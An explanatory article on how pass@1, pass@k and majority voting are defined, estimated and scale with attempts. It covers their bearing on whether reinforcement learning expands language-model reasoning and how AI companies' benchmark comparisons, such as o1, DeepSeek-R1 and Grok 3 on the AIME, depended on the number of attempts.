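# Pass@k, majority voting and whether reinforcement learning expands reasoning ability

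## What do pass@1, pass@k and majority voting measure?

Pass@1, pass@k and majority voting score language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises and programming tasks. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the expected share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the expected share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Majority voting checks only the most frequent final answer among k attempts.

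The difference between these scores is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning, the training method behind the "reasoning models" that AI companies have released since 2024. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that models trained this way did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but worse when each had hundreds. Some readers took the result as evidence that the training makes a model more reliable but not more capable. How strongly the result supports that interpretation depends on what a score over hundreds of attempts measures.

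### Attempts, temperature and verifiers

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To write a response, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers first pretrain the network to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Many models then go through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good replies.

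In studies of reinforcement learning, the base model is the model before reinforcement learning. Usually it has had only pretraining. Yue and colleagues started from pretrained models in mathematics, but in coding and visual reasoning they followed common practice and started from models that had already had instruction tuning or distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs.

The temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is. The program divides the network's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature near 0 makes the most likely token almost certain to be chosen, and a higher temperature makes less likely tokens more probable. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it produces one fixed response. Many evaluations also use nucleus sampling, or top-p, which at each step keeps only the most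 likely tokens that together hold, say, 95% of the probability.

An attempt (also "sample" or "rollout") is one complete response to one problem, drawn at random in this way. On reasoning tasks it normally contains a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A verifier then checks whether the attempt is correct. The verifier is usually a program that compares the final answer with an answer key for mathematics, a set of unit tests for code, and a proof checker for formal proofs. Comparing answers with a key does not distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, which matters more as the number of attempts grows.

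For a given model, problem, prompt and sampling setting, the verifier marks a single attempt correct with some probability p. All the scores discussed here depend on this per-problem success rate, and majority voting also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's marks to train the model. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training program then adjusts the network to make correct attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely. No person has to write example solutions or grade responses.

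The algorithm behind most of the models that Yue and colleagues compared is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, it gives attempt i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt and a negative one lowers it. Suppose that two attempts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then gives the model nothing to learn from, and the same holds if all eight are correct.

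GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that computes advantages with a second network, which estimates the expected reward. Both algorithms limit how much an update gains from moving a token's probability far from its previous value. Developers can also add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward on a problem is p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Maximising the expected reward therefore means maximising average pass@1 on the training problems. The objective does not include pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

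### Definitions of the scores

Pass@1 is the average of p over the problems in a benchmark. Evaluators usually estimate it by drawing many attempts per problem, often dozens, and averaging the marks. Some papers also use "pass@1" for the accuracy of a single greedy response per problem, which is a different quantity.

Pass@k follows from p in one step. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

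pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average of this over the problems. Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019 for programs generated from pseudocode. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, adopted it for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python. A text-similarity score could not recognise the many different programs that do the same job, so they ran each program against unit tests and counted a problem as solved if any of the k programs passed. Other authors call the same quantity coverage.

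Majority voting, also called consensus@k, cons@k or maj@k, samples k attempts, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei et al., 2022) introduced it for chains of thought under the name self-consistency. The method needs no verifier to choose the answer, but it does need a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays, proofs or programs, where two correct responses rarely match word for word.

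Best-of-N uses ratings instead of counts. A reward model, which is a network trained to score responses, rates N attempts, and the program returns the highest-rated one. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes weighted majority voting, which combines the two methods by adding up the ratings of all attempts that reach the same answer.

Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k is equivalent to best-of-k selection by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the oracle. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no knowledge of the tests. Most of the apparent gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on using the tests to pick out a correct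 program.

### An example in which the scores disagree

In an invented benchmark of ten problems, a base model has p = 0.1 on every problem. After reinforcement learning, it has p = 0.9 on seven of them and p = 0 on the other three.

Pass@1 is 10% for the base model and 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% for the trained model. With 64 attempts, the base model fails a given problem with probability 0.9^64, about 0.001, so its pass@64 is about 99.9%. The trained model is practically certain to solve the seven problems and cannot solve the other three, so its pass@64 is 70%. The base model's score is 68.6% with 11 attempts and 71.8% with 12, so it overtakes the trained model at k = 12. This value of k is called the crossover.

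For the base model, the result of a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on p. Suppose that on every problem one particular mistake, such as a forgotten factor of two, leads to the same wrong answer in 15% of attempts. The right answer, at 10%, then tends to lose the vote, and more attempts make that more likely. If the wrong attempts are instead spread over thirty different answers at 3% each, the right answer is the most common, and with enough attempts the vote picks it on all ten problems. In both cases, the trained model's vote is right on seven problems and wrong on three.

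| Score | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 10% | 63% |
| Pass@12 | 71.8% | 70% |
| Pass@64 | 99.9% | 70% |
| Majority vote in the limit, one wrong answer at 15% | 0% | 70% |
| Majority vote in the limit, wrong answers at 3% each | 100% | 70% |

Best-of-64 for the base model could lie almost anywhere in this range. It would equal pass@64 with a perfect reward model and pass@1 with one that rated attempts at random.

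Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who wants one answer to an unfamiliar problem is better off with the trained model, unless the base model's errors happen to be spread over so many different answers that majority voting picks the correct one. Someone with a reliable verifier and cheap computing might prefer the base model. In the example, the trained model regularly solves seven problems that the base model rarely solved, but it can no longer solve three others. The pass@1 column shows only the net gain from these changes.

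### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

We can't observe p directly, so we have to estimate pass@k from sampled attempts. The simplest way is to draw exactly k attempts per problem and count the problems with at least one success. This estimate is right on average, but Chen and colleagues warned that it has high variance, since each problem contributes only a yes or a no. They instead drew 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100 and used all of them in the estimate.

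Suppose that an evaluator draws n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and that c of them are correct. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Of the C(n, k) possible selections of k attempts, C(n − c, k) contain nothing but failures. The share of selections with at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and this is the estimator. To see that it is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated experiments, consider any one selection. It consists of k independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^k. Adding up over all selections, the expected number of all-failure selections is C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k. The selections overlap, but expected values add up regardless. Dividing by C(n, k) leaves (1 − p)^k, and one minus that is the true pass@k. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives the proof in this counting form,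 while Chen and colleagues reach the same result by summing over the possible values of c.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 selections, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533.

Estimating p as c/n and putting that into the formula for pass@k gives a result that is too low on average. A single example cannot show this bias. Here the plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488, which would equal the true pass@3 if p were 0.2. But with p = 0.2, ten attempts do not always contain two successes, and sometimes contain none or four. Averaged over all possible counts, the plug-in estimate is about 0.451, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.488.

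The cause is the shape of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so random errors in c/n do not cancel. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The plug-in is also equivalent to drawing k attempts from the pool of n with replacement, so the same failed attempt can come up twice, and the second draw adds no new chance of success. The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that it does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. Two laboratories testing the same model could therefore report different scores only because one drew more attempts.

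The unbiased estimator is undefined when n is smaller than k. When c = 0, it gives zero, whether the model can never solve the problem or would solve it once in ten thousand attempts. When k is close to n, a single success can move a problem's estimate from 0 to almost 1. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) criticises the metric for this high variance and the unstable rankings it produces, especially on benchmarks with few problems. Drawing several times more attempts than the largest k in the comparison makes the estimates more stable but takes more compute.

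More attempts do not make up for a shortage of problems, however. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies a formula from survey statistics that accounts for the tendency of people in the same household to give similar answers. According to the paper, n attempts at one problem provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts, where ρ is the correlation between the marks of two such attempts. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. For the trained model in the example, ρ is about 0.73, so an evaluator learns little more about the model's general success rate from a million attempts at one problem than from the first. This limit applies when the benchmark is used to estimate performance on a larger population of problems. If the evaluator wants only the model's pass@1 on those ten problems, every further attempt still reduces the error.

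Scores also depend on the sampling settings. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes each attempt less reliable but the attempts more varied, and variety helps pass@k because only one attempt has to succeed. A pass@k curve measured at one temperature therefore does not show the model's best score at every k. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 for both models in their main comparisons and tested other temperatures separately.

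### How pass@k grows with the number of attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is close to 0 when k is much smaller than 1/p and close to 1 when k is much larger. At p = 0.01, the model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success and 299 for a 95% chance. Dividing p by ten multiplies the required attempts by about ten.

| Success rate p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
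|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | ~100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pass@1 and pass@k at large k are sensitive to changes in different parts of the benchmark. At 100 attempts, problems with p of 0.1 or more are almost certain to be solved at least once, so further gains on them barely change the benchmark average. The average still changes with the number of problems whose success rates are around 0.01 or below. Raising a problem from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 adds 0.4 to its pass@1 and almost nothing to its pass@64. Raising another from 0 to 0.05 adds only 0.05 to its pass@1 but 0.96 to its pass@64.

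The benchmark's average success rate is therefore not enough to compute pass@k. The trained model in the example averages 63%, and putting 0.63 into the formula gives a pass@64 of almost exactly 100%, while the true value is 70%. Bay and Yearick proved that this shortcut overstates the score whenever k exceeds 1 and problems differ in difficulty, and that a wider spread of difficulty around the same average can only enlarge the error. They also showed that, as attempts increase, pass@k approaches the share of problems on which p is above zero.

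Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the most influential measurements of such curves in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 attempts per problem on grade-school mathematics word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), formal proofs in the Lean language and competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real bugs in published software, they drew only 250 attempts per problem because of the cost.

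Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Pythia-160M, a very small model even then, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems, but no Pythia model solved any of them in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small amount of code in Pythia's training data. All of these models are long out of date, but the study established that one attempt can badly understate how many problems a model can solve with more attempts.

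Several attempts from a weaker model could also cost less than one from a stronger model. With the same supporting software, five attempts per problem from DeepSeek's model solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem from GPT-4o, a stronger and more expensive OpenAI model, solved 24% for $39. The comparison relies on unit tests to pick out the successful repair, and those tests have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution. Of 122 programming problems they could check, 35 had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests.

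Over wide ranges of k, coverage c after k attempts followed an exponentiated power law, c ≈ exp(a × k^b), with constants a and b fitted to each model and task. The fit was poor in places, most visibly on the formal proofs. Within a family of models, the coverage curves had similar slopes when plotted against k on a logarithmic scale, and differed mainly by a sideways shift. The better model therefore needs fewer attempts, by a constant factor, to reach any given coverage. Curves that differ only by a sideways shift never cross, so a base model's curve can cross its trained version's only if training also changes the curve's shape.

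The power law was puzzling at first because, for a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k, much faster than any power law. With p = 0.1, going from 10 attempts to 100 cuts that chance from 35% to 0.003%. In a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts reduces the remaining failures by the same factor, which is small for some models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the regularity to the mix of problems. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it, so the share of failures tracks the share of problems with p below about 1/k. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure would be exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. The chance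 of failure on each problem falls exponentially with k, but the average over problems falls as a power law because some harder problems always remain.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that, in general, the negative logarithm of coverage falls as k^(−b) when the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). This logarithm nearly equals the share of failures when coverage is high. The converse also holds under mild conditions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) later derived the same relation. To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the *Large Language Monkeys* data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on individual problems fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for independent attempts requires, and the success rates were concentrated near zero as expected.

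They also proposed forecasting the curve at large k by fitting a distribution to the success rates from fewer attempts. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the relative error was about ten times smaller than with the usual way of extending the curve. On a real benchmark, the forecast depends on the shape assumed for the distribution at success rates below 1/n. In that range, n attempts per problem show only how many problems went unsolved, not how hard each one was.

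At very large values of k, the score stops being informative about reasoning. A model that gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability would eventually solve every problem, as Brown and colleagues remarked, and so would a program that picks tokens at random. Nucleus sampling removes this guarantee because it sets the probability of the discarded tokens to zero. Any claim about which problems a model can solve therefore needs a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues argued that their limits, which ranged from hundreds to about a thousand attempts, were realistic.

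### Why majority voting levels off

Self-consistency was introduced to get better answers from existing models without further training. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem can usually be solved in several ways that lead to its one correct answer, while mistaken attempts are less likely to agree with one another. They tested four language models from 2022 or earlier on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic tasks, sampling 40 attempts per question and repeating each experiment ten times. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with a single greedy response to 74.4% with majority voting. The weakest model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. It stayed at 0% on a task that required joining the last letters of four words, and voting cannot return an answer that never appears among the attempts.

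Weighting each attempt by the probability the model gave it, corrected for the length of the response, made little difference. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1% with the weighting and 74.4% with a plain count. The model had assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong attempts, so its confidence in a single derivation was barely any guide to whether the answer was correct, while how often the answer came up was a useful one.

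As the number of attempts grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer in one attempt, summed over all the chains of thought that lead to it. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that majority voting fails in the limit whenever a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Wu and colleagues showed that accuracy on a whole benchmark converges to the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct, and that the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The right answer can win with only 10% of the votes, as long as every other answer gets less.

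The number of attempts majority voting needs to find a model's most common answer depends on how close the leading answers are. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's mathematics model Minerva, estimates this number from p1 and p2, the probabilities of the two most common answers. Even in the worst case, about 4/(p1 − p2)^2 attempts are enough to identify the more common one with 95% confidence. A lead of ten percentage points requires at most 400 attempts, and a lead of two points at most 10,000. On most problems the lead is larger than that, which is why Minerva's majority-voting accuracy levelled off early while pass@k kept rising.

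More votes can lower the score. For example, a test might consist of yes-or-no questions, half with p = 0.8 and half with p = 0.45. One attempt gives 62.5% accuracy on average. With nine votes, accuracy is almost perfect on the first half and only slightly lower than before on the second, for a total of about 68%. With 101 votes, most answers in the second half are wrong and total accuracy drops to about 58%. It approaches 50% as more votes are added. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 how a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this rise and fall, and *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) extends the result to arbitrary mixtures. Pass@k never falls as attempts are added, because an extra attempt cannot undo an earlier success.

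*Large Language Monkeys* contains the best-known measurement of this gap. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting an answer by majority voting, by best-of-N with a reward model that ranked highly at the time, and by a vote weighted by the same reward model. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, and all of them levelled off at around 100 attempts. The theory predicts this for the plain majority vote, since a correct answer that appears twice in 10,000 attempts won't change which answer is most common.

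A better reward model could narrow the gap. Wu and colleagues argued that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average, and weighted voting beat plain voting throughout their experiments. It still has a limit, which depends on the mistakes of both the reward model and the language model. Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and selection accuracy the "identifiability gap". It consists of the problems for which a model produces a correct answer that nobody can pick out without already knowing it.

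When unit tests or a proof checker can identify the correct attempt, a user can achieve the model's coverage in practice by generating more attempts. On ordinary mathematics questions without an answer key, the user gets only the answer that a majority vote or a reward model selects. Yue and colleagues accepted that pass@k is a poor guide to practical usefulness in such cases. They used it because they wanted to know which problems a model could solve at all, and a vote or a reward model may discard a correct solution.

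## How did the number of attempts shape claims about reasoning models?

In the abstract of their 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex, Chen and colleagues reported that the model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. When reasoning models appeared three years later, their developers also published several scores per model, but mostly used majority voting instead of pass@k. OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI all reported majority-vote scores from 64 attempts on the same series of mathematics contests. In some of their comparisons, which model scored higher depended on the number of attempts.

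### Codex and unit tests

The problems came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. Chen and colleagues wrote them by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published exercises. Each task gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and has 7.7 unit tests on average.

Chen and colleagues presented repeated sampling as an approximation of ordinary programming, in which people try an approach, run the tests and fix what fails. The comparison is reasonable when the tests exist before the program does, because a programmer can then run all 100 candidates and keep one that passes, without reading the others. This takes extra computing and some precautions. An unknown program can do damage when it runs, so Chen and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest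 of the system.

The 100-attempt score matters less for autocompletion, where the user has written no tests and wants to see one suggestion. Choosing that suggestion by average log-probability worked better than choosing at random, but choosing by total log-probability sometimes did slightly worse.

The paper shows three sample problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the first two and would have a 39% chance of solving the third. The rise from 28.8% to 70.2% therefore comes mainly from problems that Codex usually failed.

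Comparing models with unequal numbers of attempts can be misleading. In the same results, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, solved 11.6% of HumanEval with one attempt and 27.7% with 100. A chart comparing GPT-J's 100-attempt score with Codex's single-attempt score would have made the models look nearly equal, although Codex solved about two and a half times as many problems as GPT-J whether both had one attempt or 100.

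### OpenAI's three scores for o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and reported its results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students. Each exam has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions each year, so an AIME benchmark usually has 30 problems.

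On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose the best of 1,000. The last two results differ in both the number of attempts and the selection method, so a reader cannot tell how much each contributed to the gain. In its announcement, OpenAI did not explain how the scoring function worked or report the share of problems that o1 solved at least once in 1,000 attempts, which is the highest score any selection method could have reached.

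OpenAI's post on o1 opens by saying that the model places among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a math exam. Further down, OpenAI bases that ranking on a score of 93%, or 13.9 questions out of 15. The opening does not mention that this score took 1,000 attempts per question, while a student sits the exam once. With one attempt per question, o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15.

OpenAI separated the effects of selection and extra attempts more clearly in programming. It trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the same rules as the contestants. The model had ten hours to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions per problem. It generated many more programs than it could submit, and the system chose among them using the contest's public tests, tests the model wrote, and a learned scoring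 function.

With 50 selected submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average, so selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362.14, above the gold medal threshold.

An appendix to the announcement gives o1's scores for a single attempt and for a majority vote over 64 attempts. Voting raised its AIME score from 74.4% to 83.3%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, rose only from 77.3% to 78.0%. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so mistaken attempts agree more often than on the AIME.

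According to the appendix, voting also reversed the order of o1 and o1-preview, an early version of the model, on GPQA. With one attempt, o1 led 77.3% to 73.3%, but with voting, o1-preview led 78.3% to 78.0%. This reversal is probably a reporting error. The appendix gives separate scores for biology, chemistry and physics, which account for 19, 93 and 86 of the questions. Weighting the subject scores by those numbers reproduces every other overall GPQA score in the table to within 0.3 points, but gives 74.2% for o1-preview with voting instead of the reported 78.3%.

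The order changes only in biology. With one attempt, o1 led o1-preview by 69.2% to 65.9%, but with voting, o1-preview led by 73.7% to 68.4%. Biology has only 19 questions, so the second lead amounts to one question.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the size of the test

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek released that January. The company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1 on examples of long chains of thought before the reinforcement learning and added further rounds of training afterward, partly because R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its accuracy reached 86.7% with a majority vote among 64 attempts per problem.

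In the paper, pass@1 is the average score of several sampled responses to each question, although the researchers call this method "pass@k evaluation". They chose sampling because they had found that greedy decoding made long responses more repetitive and gave very different results for different checkpoints, which are saved stages of the same model. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and drew between 4 and 64 responses per question depending on the size of the benchmark.

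Averaging over many runs matters on a test as small as the AIME, where one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. If a model had a 70% chance on every problem, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, or about two and a half problems. Averaging 64 runs would reduce this to about one point. The noise is lower on a real exam because some problems are so easy or so hard that the model's result on them hardly varies.

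DeepSeek compared its models with OpenAI's on both scores. The comparison included smaller models based on Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. QwQ-32B-Preview was an open reasoning model from the Qwen series.

| Model, on AIME 2024 | One attempt | Majority of 64 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (September 2024) | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% | 15.7 |
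| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 10.3 |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 80.0% | 16.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 |

o1 led R1-Zero by 3.4 points with one attempt but trailed it by 3.4 points with voting. The distilled 7B model trailed the 14B model by 14 points with one attempt but overtook it with voting. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ were nearly tied with one attempt but 20 points apart with voting.

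The 7B model was right in little more than half of its attempts, but its most common answer was right on 25 of the 30 problems. Its voted score was therefore much higher than a user's chance of getting a correct answer by asking once.

The voted scores are too coarse to rank models that score close together. R1-Zero beat o1 by 26 problems to 25, and the 7B model beat the 14B by 25 to 24. Under a standard sign test, which considers only the problems on which two models differ, a gap between voted scores on 30 problems must be at least six problems, or 20 percentage points, to be significant at the 5% level. Even the gap between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ is significant only if QwQ solved no problem that the Llama model missed.

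Small differences in pass@1 need the same caution. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1 as slightly surpassing the December 2024 version of o1 on AIME 2024, scoring 79.8% against 79.2%. The difference is less than a fifth of one problem. The two scores also came from different evaluations, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China and DeepSeek took its score from OpenAI's reports.

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero as evidence that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning ability without worked examples. The main evidence was the rise in pass@1 from 15.6% to 71.0%. The paper does not report how many of the problems the base model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, so the gain could have come from problems the base model already solved occasionally, problems it never solved, or both.

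### The Grok 3 dispute

In February 2025, a week after the release of that year's AIME problems, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced two reasoning models, Grok 3 (Think) and the smaller Grok 3 mini (Think). It reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The text gave no number of attempts for several other scores, including 84.6% on GPQA, 79.4% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and 95.8% for Grok 3 mini on AIME 2024.

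Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee then objected on X that people were comparing xAI's voted scores with a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting. The o3-mini-high score of 86.6% was its average on the two 2025 exams, as measured by MathArena, an independent project that tests models on mathematics competitions. xAI had also published lower, single-attempt scores for its own models.

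| Model, on AIME 2025 | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in the comparison |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |

With one attempt each, o3-mini-high led Grok 3 by 9.3 points, or nearly three problems. When Grok 3 had 64 attempts and o3-mini-high still had one, Grok 3 led by 6.7 points, or two problems. Of xAI's own models, Grok 3 mini did better than Grok 3 with one attempt but worse with voting.

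Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that his company had followed OpenAI's own practice. He had a point, since OpenAI's charts for o1 had shown majority-vote scores as a shaded area above the single-attempt bars. But those charts also showed majority-vote scores for GPT-4o, so readers could compare the models at equal numbers of attempts.

Data Phoenix disputed Babuschkin's defence by citing a different OpenAI comparison, in which o3-mini-high with one attempt beat the older o1 with 64 votes. A new model's win is stronger evidence that it is better when the older model gets more attempts than when both get the same number. If the new model needs 64 attempts to beat its rival's one, the result does not show which is better on equal terms. With one attempt each, o3-mini-high scored higher than Grok 3.

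Voted scores for both models would still have been useful. R1-Zero gained nearly twice as much from voting as o1 did, so o3-mini-high's 86.6% doesn't show what it would have scored with voting. If voting had helped o3-mini-high only a little, Grok 3 might have been the better choice for someone willing to pay for 64 attempts.

Others argued that comparing scores at equal numbers of attempts is still unfair unless the comparison also accounts for compute. A vote among 64 attempts takes about 64 times as much compute as one attempt of the same length. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, evaluated OpenAI's o3 with 6 and with 1,024 samples per task, the larger number took 172 times as much compute.

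The length of an attempt matters too. OpenAI showed that o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME rose as the model used more computing for its chain of thought, and it reported most of the announcement's scores at the maximum setting. DeepSeek allowed its models up to 32,768 tokens per response. One attempt by a verbose model can therefore use more computing than several attempts by a concise one, and pass@1 does not measure this difference.

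People who repeat the scores can easily leave out the number of attempts. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary of the release, reported that xAI's reasoning models had outperformed o3-mini-high and other leading models. It described the setting used for xAI's models only as "a large but unspecified amount of computation at inference".

### Parallel agents and effort settings

In later xAI releases, the product itself did some of the parallel work. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported the company's 2025 results on a test of 2,500 expert-written academic questions. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution. Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several AI agents on a problem, scored 44.4%.

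It is unclear what counts as one attempt for a system like Grok 4 Heavy. The user asks once and receives one answer, so the result can count as pass@1 even if several agents worked on the question separately. Such a system has some of the advantages that voting has over a single model, with a similar increase in compute. Scientific American reported scores of 26.9% for Google's Gemini Pro and 24.9% for o3, the nearest competitors, both with tools. The closest xAI equivalent is Grok 4, at 38.6%. Using Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% instead adds nearly six points to xAI's lead.

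Independent testing can remove some of these differences. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by the research institute Epoch AI, combined the institute's own evaluations with MathArena's for several competitions, including the AIME. Grok 4 scored 88% on this combined measure, while the previous leaders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, tied at 85%. Epoch AI called this a small step forward.

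By 2026, interpreting an xAI model's score required knowing which variant had been tested. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that xAI offered developers Grok 4.20 with reasoning, without reasoning, and in a multi-agent mode. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the variant with reasoning 48 on its index of general ability, compared with 57 each for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. That score does not show what the multi-agent mode could do.

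Differences in settings put Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, at a disadvantage. *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (Owen, 2026), an article on a software review site, reports that xAI's model card compared Grok 4.6 at "high" effort with competitors at "max". Effort settings control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Grok 4.6 scored 26.0%, against 43.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 34.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The card disclosed the difference in footnotes, but Owen says most articles that repeated the numbers left the footnotes out.

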